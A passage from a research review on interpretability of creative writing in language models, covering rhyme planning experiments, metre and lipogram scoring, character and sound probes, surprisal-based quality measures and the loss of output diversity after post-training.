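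In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues had earlier applied a stricter test to the carrot couplet. They counted an SAE feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word from the text. Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but no feature passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, when features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select the word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

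### Why the results differ

The studies intervened at different places, with different instruments, and counted different things as success.

| Study | Models | Intervention | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | features, at the newline | line ends in the injected word | 70% of cases over 25 poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | features, at earlier tokens | later word disappears and the words before it change | none on the carrot couplet |
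| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion | steering, at the last word or newline | line ends in the target rhyme family | last word: all models; newline: strong in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | features, at the end of the first line | new rhyme appears, and the line prepares for it | about 40% in larger models; little preparation |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6–70 billion | patching, at the last word or newline | line ends in the other rhyme | newline: 63% in Gemma-3-27B, near zero elsewhere |
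| Jacopin | 4 open models, 0.6–2.6 billion | features and patching, at the newline | line ends in the other rhyme | patching: 11 of 1,260 against 4 (Gemma 2 2B) |

Most of the disagreement comes from where the intervention is made. Changing the last word's activation in an early layer is much like changing the word itself, so it will affect any model that can rhyme, even one that improvises. Maar and colleagues count this effect as forward planning and find planning everywhere, while Ma and Rui count it as looking back at the rhyme word and find planning in only one model. Their measurements agree where they overlap. An effect at the newline is better evidence of a plan because the newline has no sound of its own. A patch there can change the rhyme only if the model has carried the sound to the newline and uses it later.

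By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B all show evidence of a plan at the newline, but the plans may differ. In Haiku, the features stood for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", whereas the experiments on the Gemma models switched one rhyme sound for another and may have changed only the sound.

Size doesn't fully explain which models do this. Jacopin suggests that his models may have been too small, and he may be right, but Llama-3.1-70B shows no newline effect and Gemma2 9B does. Tokenization doesn't fully explain the difference either. Qwen and Llama treat the comma and newline at the end of a line as one token, while Gemma treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also treat them as two and show no effect. Some unidentified difference in architecture or training may be responsible.

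The choice of method matters less than one might expect. When Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering instead of patching, they got the same result for the largest model of each family. Null results from feature-based tests are the most doubtful. Jacopin chose his features by the words they promote, which favours features that act on the next token, so he would have missed a plan stored in some other form. His patching test doesn't have this weakness because it copies the whole activation.

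The choice of success measure can hide an effect. In an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including steering and patching, and all six scored zero. He counted a success only when one chosen word became the model's top prediction, which he later called the wrong measure. When he recorded probabilities instead, and also suppressed the original rhyme, injecting a feature raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46.

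The first version of that paper presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site. A correction in July 2026 withdrew the claim because the position where the intervention worked was the last token of the prompt, just before the missing rhyme word. Pushing a model towards "around" there makes it more likely to write "around" next, whether or not it plans.

### Planning outside verse

Jacopin calls it "prolepsis" when a model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it. To find out whether this happens beyond rhyme and factual recall, he looked for features that might carry a plan in programming, where the start of a function limits what it can return, and in cooking, where the name of a dish limits its ingredients. He searched all 2.6 million features of the larger transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, using 60 programming terms and more than 170 cooking terms.

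The search returned 1,883 hits for programming and 628 for cooking, all of which he judged to be false positives. Features that matched "long" concerned duration, not the data type. Features that matched "for" also promoted its Russian and German translations, so they represented the preposition. Features that matched "stock" concerned financial stock. For rhyme, by contrast, he had found 35 groups of features sorted by sound in a smaller transcoder for the same model.

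Jacopin suspects that rhyme has its own features because the web contains so much verse. His direct evidence is limited, since putting HTML emphasis tags around the rhyme words only raised the model's rhyming rate from 78 to 81%. But the failed search raises the possibility that researchers study planning in rhyme because their tools can detect it there. English has a limited set of rhyme sounds, which a dictionary lists, but there is no similar list of the ways a story might end.

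The search also required more than the original finding did. Haiku's "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, and has no special connection with poetry. A plan for a piece of code could likewise use an ordinary feature for the English verb "sort".

Nainani and colleagues report such a case in Gemma-2-2B, the model that produced "a crunchy habit" by improvising. They gave it short programming problems, including forming the largest possible number from a list of digits. As the model wrote the word "digits", a feature that promoted "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began a different program that never sorted the digits and failed the tests. On other problems the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

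This evidence is weaker than it looks. When a program takes a different approach, later words from the old approach tend to disappear anyway, so the loss of "sort" adds little evidence beyond the change in the next token. The feature also had to promote "sort" to count, which rules out some coincidences but not all.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a cleaner test of planning than rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen prompted Qwen-3 with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for the planned noun were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and where a model had chosen wrongly, multiplying their activations by five made the right article much more likely.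 Maar and colleagues steered models' answers to questions in a similar way, and the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in all 23 models.

Researchers can also detect planning outside rhyme, but the other examples have little to do with literature. A model that plans the word "accountant" is planning one word ahead, and a model that plans a rhyme is planning perhaps eight words ahead. Neither result shows whether a model that starts a detective story has already planned who the culprit is, so a rhyme study can't be cited as evidence that it has.

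### Forced and natural rhymes

Here are three ways to follow the line "The fox came down the hill at night":

*And stopped beneath the yellow light*

*And found the henhouse bolted tight*

*And ate the hen, which wasn't right*

All three get full marks under the dictionary. Most readers would probably call the third forced, because its last clause seems to be there only to supply the rhyme. Rhyme scores also don't measure whether the word suits the poem or whether the reader has seen the same pair many times before.

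Backward planning looks closer to what a poet does, since it concerns how the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. A poet who has settled on "light" can put a lamp or a moon in the line so that the word fits naturally. But the third ending is also shaped to reach its last word, and that is its flaw. An experiment showing that a planned word influences earlier words therefore can't by itself distinguish skilful verse from clumsy verse.

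The lines that Haiku wrote under injection vary in how much they prepare for the injected word. After "There once was a bot named Claude," with "green" injected, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green." This counts as a success because the line ends in the injected word, though it doesn't rhyme and makes little sense. Three of the four "green" lines that Lindsey and colleagues print attach the word with "and", which is about the least preparation possible. The "rabbit" lines prepare for their word more. Haiku continued a poem about boxes of books with "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where the whole image changes to suit the animal.

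The fill-in test of Maar and colleagues comes closer to measuring fit. If a model that has never seen the first line still supplies "light", the word must follow fairly naturally from the rest of its own line. However, the test favors predictable words. "Bathed in a golden" leads to "light" because it is a stock phrase, while a surprising last word that readers would admire scores as low as a clumsy one. Padding can also pass, since "Which wasn't" might well lead to "right". Freshness would need a separate score, such as how often the two rhyme words appear together in published verse.

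Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether steered text made sense. They took openings from a collection of simple children's stories, steered the models towards a chosen word using features found in couplets, and checked whether the output contained the word, was coherent, and had adapted the context to fit the word. Few outputs met all three conditions, although larger models met them more often. The paper's examples are ordinary phrases such as "had a recurring dream".

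A more direct experiment could test whether backward planning makes verse better. In Gemma2 9B, researchers could block the two heads that carry the rhyme while the model writes most of the second line, then restore them for the last word. If the heads work as Maar and colleagues describe, the model should still rhyme, but it would choose the earlier words with less information about the rhyme. Readers who don't know which lines had the heads blocked could compare them with normal lines that end in the same word and mark the rhymes that sound forced. If they mark the blocked lines more often, the heads improve the verse in a way that checking for rhymes with a dictionary would miss. If they can't tell the difference, backward planning in this model is interesting as a mechanism but contributes little that a reader would notice.

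## Metre, length and forbidden letters as targets

Rhyme depends on the last word of a line, but metre, length rules and forbidden letters apply to a whole text. Metre is a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables. A length rule fixes the number of syllables, words or lines, and a lipogram is a text that never uses a certain letter. A short program can check any of these rules, although the result for metre depends on how the programmer decides which syllables are stressed.

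### Scoring

English verse repeats a small group of syllables called a foot. The most common metre, according to *A Comparison of Feature-Based and Neural Scansion of Poetry* (2017), is iambic pentameter, which has five feet, each with an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one. The fox couplet has four such feet per line. With 0 for an unstressed syllable and 1 for a stressed one, each line's template is 01010101, and a simple score is the share of syllables that match it. A program can look up each word's stress pattern in the CMU dictionary.

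| Line | Pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|
| and STOPPED be-NEATH the YEL-low LIGHT | 01010101 | 8/8 |
| and STOPPED UN-der the YEL-low LIGHT | 01100101 | 6/8 |

The couplet's first line, "The fox came down the hill at night", also sounds regular, but it scores only 6 out of 8. The dictionary lists "came" and "at" as stressed because it records how each word sounds when said alone. The program could let one-syllable words count as either stressed or unstressed, but then any eight of them get full marks, including "Night hill the at fox down came the". Names and invented words may have no entry, a limit that *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) mentions in its study of rhyme.

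Scansion, the marking of a line's stresses, can be ambiguous even with perfect pronunciations. In Ottoman verse, which has its own system of long and short syllables, a line often fits more than one metre, according to *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (2026). *ALBERTI, a Multilingual Domain Specific Language Model for Poetry Analysis* (2023) notes that poets may also merge neighbouring syllables in Spanish, English and German verse. Stress is easier to find in Greek because accent marks show it, and the program in *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reads it directly from the spelling.

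Counting words or lines requires only a rule for cases such as hyphenated words, while counting syllables requires a dictionary. *Shaer* (2026), which describes a system that generates Arabic poetry, reports both the share of poems with exactly the requested length and a softer score for how close the others come. A softer score like this suits a mechanistic study better.

Lipograms, texts that avoid a chosen letter, are the simplest to check. "A fox ran down a hill at night" has no "e", and changing "ran" to "came" breaks the rule. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) chose "e" for its collection of book-length lipograms because a program can check the ban without error. However, a text can pass the check by using a trick, so the human raters in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) had to watch for answers in a foreign language, needless accents and Cyrillic letters that look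 like Latin ones.

For all three constraints, a small change to the prompt can reverse which of two next words the rule favours:

| Constraint | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Words to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | fox line, then "And stopped" | fox line, then "And halted" | "beneath", "under" |
| Word count | "Five words: The fox slept all day" | "Six words: The fox slept all day" | full stop, "long" |
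| Lipogram | "No letter E: A fox" | "No letter R: A fox" | "ran", "came" |

The metre pair works because an unstressed syllable should follow "stopped" and a stressed one should follow "halted". A model might be more likely to produce "halted under" just because the phrase is more common, so researchers should run the same pair in ordinary prose and subtract any effect they find there. They also need to check that each word is a single token.

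A literary passage and its rewrite make a less precise pair, because the model may change more than the constraint requires. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) had a language model rewrite a passage from *The Great Gatsby* once for each banned letter. With "b" banned, "remember" became "keep in mind", but "feel like criticizing" also became "want to criticize", although the original phrase has no "b".

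### Do models represent letters and sounds?

A language model receives each token as an identification number, which does not encode the token's spelling or pronunciation. A study of metre, length or forbidden letters must therefore first establish that the model represents the relevant property.

To write a lipogram, a model has to be able to tell whether a token contains the forbidden letter. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained probes to predict this from token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The probes were right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, both old models, where guessing would be right half the time. These figures are for tokens matched for length. Without matching, they were about four points higher, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter.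 A model that relied on this information would misjudge about three tokens in 20 even at 84% accuracy.

Later layers may supply more information about spelling than the embeddings do. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B could spell out 94% of the tokens tested. Probes on its embeddings recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time but did worse on later letters, which became easy to read only about halfway through the network. But the probes on later layers read the position where the model was about to write the letter, so they may have detected the upcoming output. A model writing a lipogram doesn't spell its words out and may never assemble this information.

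Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They tested 16 open models with a sentence that contained no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Probes on the word's own tokens recovered its first, last and most frequent letters better than guesses based on simpler facts such as the word's length. About 70% of this advantage was present in the embedding. Asking a question about the word added a second signal in the later layers at the end of the prompt, and this signal was stronger in larger models.

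Putting the question before the word changed the word's encoding no more than an arbitrary rewording did. If a letter ban works the same way, researchers should look for its effect at the position where the model picks its next word, since the words already written may be encoded the same way with or without the ban.

The nearest causal evidence for lipograms comes from letter counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) patched activations between prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and the same prompt with "ada". They concluded that early and middle layers encode the right count and that a few late components, mostly MLPs, then suppress it. Their models answered at close to the chance rate of 33%, and they patched only pairs in which the clean run favoured the right answer, so the results cover only selected cases. Acharya and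 colleagues also criticise the study for omitting control tasks. In Acharya and colleagues' own experiments, probes for counts beat simple guesses only after the researchers had removed shortcuts such as word length. None of this work shows how a model avoids a forbidden letter while it writes.

The evidence on sound is better. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on the embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B to identify the phonemes (distinct speech sounds) in a word. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for random embeddings. They then asked the model for rhymes with "leet" while editing that word's embedding, subtracting the probe's direction for its vowel and adding the direction for the vowel in "let". As they strengthened the edit, the model tended to switch to rhymes with the new vowel. Patching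 also identified one attention head that carries sound from the target word to the end of the prompt. This head scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for the next best component.

Syllable counts can also be partly read from a model's activations. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, found that a probe a fifth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B explained 71% of the variance in syllable count. The probe did worse when token boundaries matched syllable boundaries poorly. Their control used random vectors, which doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe estimated syllables from word length.

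Metre also depends on stress. No published study appears to have traced stress or metre causally inside a language model, or even probed for stress in a model not trained to scan verse. *Predicting metrical patterns in Spanish poetry with language models* (González-Blanco, 2020) reports that models fine-tuned on scansion predict metrical patterns reasonably well, but they may have learned the stresses from the fine-tuning.

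A first probe could use "insult", which is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb. Both forms are spelled the same, so the probe can't rely on spelling. It could still succeed by distinguishing nouns from verbs, so researchers should also test words like "reply", whose stress doesn't change.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The most complete account of a length constraint is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues prose wrapped at a fixed width. The prompt doesn't state the width, but by the third line the model predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability. In the paper's main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model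 starts a new line.

Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline. Ten features represent this count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Each of these heads responds most strongly at a different distance from the line's edge, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left. Features in late layers then combine this estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write, and raise the probability of a newline if the word won't fit.

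The average activations for the different counts lie close to a curve in a space of only six dimensions. When the researchers deleted this space from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

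Their first attempt, using only probes and patching, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't expected the model to represent the line width only at newlines. They learned what to measure from feature graphs, which would also be a good starting point for studying syllable counts in verse. They have published graphs of a similar prompt for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

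Acharya and colleagues' probes could read a word's length from the end of a prompt that asked for it, but not from the word's own tokens. This seems to contradict part of this account, but it is compatible with the token lengths that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku's embeddings. The probes had to beat a prediction from the set of letters in the word, which already gives a good idea of its length.

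A character count may not help with metre, since "strength" and "aluminum" both have eight letters but have one syllable and four. Researchers could use such words to build lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of syllables, then test which count predicts where a model ends a line of verse. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that are common in training data and that the model performs consistently well. Line breaking meets both conditions. Lipograms, which forbid certain letters, are rare, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* reports that models often fail at them.

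### Constraints that apply at every token

For both line breaks and rhymes, the model has to keep track of something throughout the line but acts on it at a single token, so one logit difference can measure the behaviour. By contrast, a lipogram can fail at any token and metre at any syllable.

Passing or failing a whole text is a poor measure for such running constraints. If a model gives forbidden tokens a total probability of 2% at each step, the chance that a 50-token text contains at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If an ablation doubles the probability to 4%, the chance rises to only 87%, and a researcher would need many texts to detect the change. A better measure is the log-odds at each position, where *p* is the total probability of all tokens that would break the rule:

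log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This measure extends the logit difference from two tokens to two groups of tokens. In the example it rises from −3.9 to −3.2 at every position, so a single text provides 50 measurements. The most useful positions are those where the rule changes the likely next word. After "A fox ran down", a model with no ban would probably write "the", so a low probability for "the" shows the ban's effect. Words that span several tokens need care, since under the ban "hous" can become "housing" but not "house". For metre, the two groups should contain only words of two or more syllables, whose stress is fixed.

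The intervention also has to change, because patching one position affects one choice, and at the next token the model can attend to the instruction and follow it again. Researchers can patch the token that names the banned letter, which may affect every later choice, or ablate a head at all positions. Hanna and Ameisen used a narrower method for rhyme, redirecting the attention of five heads from the end of the first line to a marker at the start of the text. The same method could redirect attention away from the banned letter at every step.

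Researchers can keep the texts from diverging during these tests by feeding the model a fixed passage and reading the log-odds at each position. They must also switch off any filter that removes forbidden tokens before sampling, because with a filter even a model that has learned nothing about spelling can write a perfect lipogram.

### When a broken rule makes better verse

"I think I need to buy another lamp" is flawless iambic pentameter. King Lear's line over his dead daughter, "Never, never, never, never, never", stresses the wrong syllable in all five feet and scores 0 out of 10 for metre. Few readers would consider this a mistake, since the reversed stresses are part of what makes the line harrowing.

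Scoring systems treat such departures as faults. The Ottoman system labels them "flaws", and its test poems include work by Fuzûlî, one of the most admired poets in the language. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reports that modern Korean poets often abandon fixed metre and build rhythm from phrasing and breath, while language models tend to produce more uniform lines. A score for regularity could therefore rank the models above the poets.

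*Phun-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which readers rated poems by GPT-3.5 above human ones for rhythm, among other qualities. But better form doesn't always make writing seem more creative. In *Measuring Creativity in Co-Writing with AI*, Ọlátúnjí and Sheppard's study of 30 writers, support tools such as rhyming dictionaries raised the density of rhyme for experienced participants, but no tool significantly increased how creative participants found their own poems. A study this small could have missed a modest effect.

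A lipogram has no such exceptions, since a stray "e" is nearly always a mistake. But in *Gatsby Without the 'E'*, the rewritten text became steadily less similar to the original as the banned letters made up more of the original. The paper uses this similarity as a measure of quality, although a rewrite can move away from Fitzgerald's wording and still be good. Explaining how a model writes lipograms would show how it replaces its most likely word with another that makes sense, which is a useful skill under any constraint.

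For metre, researchers can at least test whether a model's departures come from inability. They can ask the model for strictly regular verse, and then for verse on the same subject without requiring strict metre. If it breaks the metre equally often in both, it probably can't keep to it. If its verse scans perfectly on request but reverses a foot when strict metre isn't required, the reversal is worth explaining, and readers can judge whether it improves the verse by comparing the line with a regular version.

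## Surprisal and diversity as targets

A poem can follow every formal rule and still be predictable. Predictability seems convenient to measure because a language model computes a probability for every token it reads or writes. Researchers use these probabilities to measure different things. Surprisal measures how unexpected an existing text is, entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are, and diversity measures how much several texts differ from one another.

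### Three measures and their shared weakness

The surprisal of a token, in bits, is

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

Suppose that after "And stopped beneath the yellow" a model gives "light" a probability of 1/2, "moon" 1/4, and "gorse" and "door" 1/8 each. Then "light" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "gorse" has 3. Researchers score a passage by averaging the surprisal of its tokens.

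Entropy is the average surprisal of all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ P(token) log₂ P(token)

For the couplet, this is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits, whichever word comes next.

Diversity requires several complete texts. A common measure takes every pair of texts and averages their dissimilarity:

D = average of (1 − similarity)

If three stories have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, then D = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3.

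A model can have high entropy and low diversity. For example, a model that compares time to a river or a thief with equal probability, and always words each comparison the same way, has an output entropy of 1 bit. Another model that always compares time to a river, but chooses independently and with equal probability between two synonyms in ten places, has an entropy of 10 bits, even though it has only one idea instead of two.

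Random text scores high on all these measures. If a program draws each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the entropy of each choice is the maximum, log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The text's average surprisal under a language model with that vocabulary would also be at least 15.6 bits, while published fiction usually gets between 3 and 6. Two random strings share almost no phrases and no subject, so they would score as very different on most measures of diversity.

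A high sampling temperature makes a model's text more random, because dividing the logits by a larger number before the softmax evens out the probabilities. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature of the open model OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2.0. The n-gram novelty of its writing kept rising, but beyond some point the quality fell, so they combine novelty with a quality score from another model. Such scores need checking too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) asked trained 7-billion-parameter models which of two texts was "more creative", and they didn't reliably prefer a story to the same words in scrambled order.

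### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu try to separate good surprises from noise by measuring surprisal twice. In their theory, character, plot, diction and theme together make a good writing choice almost inevitable, yet someone who didn't know those constraints would hardly have predicted it. They express this as mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is the choice and Y is everything that constrains it. Since nobody can list all the constraints on a scene, their experiment uses the preceding text as Y:

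score = average surprisal without the preceding text − average surprisal with it

Random text scores about zero because no context helps to predict it. But a model could score extremely high by copying an earlier page word for word, since the copy would be hard to predict on its own and almost perfectly predictable after the original.

The score also isn't quite mutual information, which is an average over many passages and contexts and can't be negative. A single passage's score is negative whenever the context makes that passage less likely. One of the weakened passages scored −0.017. Zou and Xu attribute this to estimation noise, but a slightly unhelpful context would explain it equally well.

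The experiment used 20 passages of fiction, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English, by 13 authors including Stephen King and Tana French. A team member with more than 20 years of professional writing experience wrote a weaker version of each, replacing specific choices with formulaic ones while keeping the text readable. In King's passage, for example, a woman told she must appear on stage feels "a bolt of fright", which the weaker version changes to "a little bit tired". The probabilities came from the base version of Qwen1.5-7B. The original scored higher in all 20 pairs. The originals averaged 0.689 bits per token and the weaker versions 0.320.

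### What the 20 pairs support

The theory describes good writing as surprising without its context and predictable with it. Zou and Xu publish both surprisals for every passage, so readers can check each half separately. One Chinese writer, whom they call Author B, supplies seven of the pairs.

| Result | All 20 pairs | Author B (7) | Other authors (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original is more surprising without context | 10 | 1 | 9 |
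| Original is less surprising with context | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Original has the higher score | 20 | 7 | 13 |

Without context, the originals are more surprising than the weakened versions in only half of the pairs, and average surprisal is nearly equal (4.33 bits for the originals and 4.27 for the weakened versions). With context, the averages are 3.64 and 3.95, so about 85% of the originals' advantage comes from how much easier they are to predict in context. This difference is less consistent than the perfect result, since the originals are easier to predict in 14 pairs and harder in 6. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Outside Author B's work, the split is 7 to 6.

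King's passage shows how an original can win without being more predictable. Its surprisal falls from 4.039 to 3.382 when the model sees the context, while that of the weakened version falls from 3.715 to 3.348. The original has the larger drop, but the weakened version is slightly more predictable in context. (The paper's appendix states the reverse, which contradicts its own table.)

Zou and Xu reply that their prediction is only about the difference between the two surprisals, and that rare characters, sentence length and other aspects of style also affect surprisal measured without context. This is a reasonable defence of the score, but these pairs still offer little support for the theory's claim that well-fitted choices are also rare.

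### Other explanations for the result

Only the originals share an author with the preceding pages. Any second writer is likely to depart from the habits of vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation that the model has picked up from those pages. The rewrite of King's passage also changes the present tense to the past. If the preceding chapters use the present tense, they make "says" easier to predict and "said" harder, regardless of quality.

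Repeated words also give the originals an advantage. In a passage by the Chinese author A Yuan, the narrator realises that a friend has made up her boyfriend, and recalls a lecture and a hot-spring inn from the friend's earlier stories. The weakened version omits this recollection and scores 0.513 bits lower than the original, one of the largest gaps in the study. The recollection is good writing, but it also repeats words from the context, and models predict repeated words more easily.

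A word's surprisal can fall merely because the word has already appeared in the context, even when repeating it makes no sense. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch stories. In one example, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning "again" eats an apple. The word "apple" had higher surprisal than in a coherent version of the story, but lower surprisal than in a version that had mentioned only pears.

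Some of the published books may also have been in Qwen's training data. If it had partly memorised a passage, the preceding pages would help it recall the original wording but not the rewrite. Using only texts published after the model's training would rule this out.

To produce the weakened versions, the writer loosened each passage's ties to character, plot, diction and theme. The score measures how closely a passage is tied to its context, so a positive result may show little more than that the writer followed the instruction. Zou and Xu have published only two of the pairs in full, without their contexts, so outsiders can't check how the other 18 originals differ from their rewrites.

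The study doesn't include an equally good rewrite by another author. A second novelist could read the same preceding chapters and write their own version of the scene, and readers who didn't know who wrote which could confirm that the two versions were equally good. If the new version scored as low as the weakened one, the score would mainly reflect a change of author. If it scored as high as the original, Zou and Xu's interpretation would be much stronger.

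For a mechanistic study, surprisal works better at one word than over a passage. Takmaz and colleagues change a single fruit in a story and measure surprisal at a single position, so they have a contrast pair and a specific place to measure. They also identified attention heads that behave differently in coherent and incoherent stories, and the effects of ablating these heads carried over between experiments. A similar study of calibrated surprise could find the words whose surprisal falls most when the context is present and trace which heads cause the fall. Copying heads would be the most likely cause, so the test words should be ones that the context implies but never mentions.

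### Measuring diversity across samples

The simplest lexical measure of diversity divides the number of distinct words or word sequences by the total number. "The fox ran home" and "The fox went home" contain eight words, five of them distinct, which gives 0.625. Long texts score lower because they repeat common words, so some measures instead divide by the number of distinct sequences expected in a randomly drawn text of the same length.

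Semantic measures compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is the texts' similarity in the formula for *D*. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different texts in a set. To calculate it, put the similarities in a matrix, divide the matrix by the number of texts, and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two stories with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4. Two identical stories would score 1, and two with a similarity of 0 would score 2.

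Embedding similarities are hard to interpret without a reference point. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

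Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is too easy, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than it appears from the raw numbers. Nobody knows how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

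### How post-training narrows stories

Jiang and colleagues do not establish what causes the similarity. Studies that compare one model at different stages of training can help identify the cause. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

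In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 outputs per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each of these stages. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in the final versions, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet in the version trained to reason before answering, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a researcher who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

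How much each training stage narrows the output depends on the data. Across 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT, in which it imitated just two other models, and another 4% during DPO. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Preference training is therefore not the only cause of the lost diversity.

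*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued published short stories. The variation among five continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO. Across different stories from *The New Yorker*, the style of the base model's continuations varied six times as much as that of the human ones, while the final model's varied about half as much as the human ones. Human writing lay between the two, so neither the highest nor the lowest diversity score would be a sensible target.

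Models that write less diverse stories can also be rated higher for quality. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, a judge model preferred the post-trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A version that skipped SFT and DPO kept nearly all its diversity, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers notice the narrowing.

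Post-training also makes individual stories more predictable. Nik Khah measured their surprisal with a model from a different family to avoid having a model score its own writing patterns. Stories from post-trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising per token than the base model's, and those from Zephyr models were 24 to 25% less surprising. However, Padmakumar and colleagues found that n-gram novelty was higher in an instruction-trained OLMo's output than in its base model's, though they tested only one such pair.

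### What a base model and its post-trained version offer

These pairs of models give mechanistic researchers a new kind of contrast, between two models run on the same text. The post-trained model has the base model's architecture and started from its parameters, so each attention head in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers can give both models the same unfinished story, find the positions where the post-trained model's entropy is furthest below the base model's, and copy the base model's activations into the post-trained model to see whether next tokens that post-training made unlikely become likely again. This assumes that an activation means roughly the same thing in both models. A useful first check is whether a probe trained on one model also works on the other.

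Post-training changes much besides diversity, including the prompt format that suits the model. Li and colleagues gave their base model only the opening of the story but gave the others an instruction in chat format, so part of the change between base and SFT may come from the prompt. The SFT and DPO versions are a cleaner comparison because they received the same format, and they still differed greatly in diversity. The wording of the prompt must also stay fixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery that avoids clichés, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of those they could classify.

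Researchers could also switch models in the middle of a text, as *CreativeInstruct* (2026) does by alternating between a base model and its aligned version. They could let the base model choose only the first few words of each story, or only the words at one turning point, and measure how much diversity this restores. That would narrow down where in the text to look for a mechanism.

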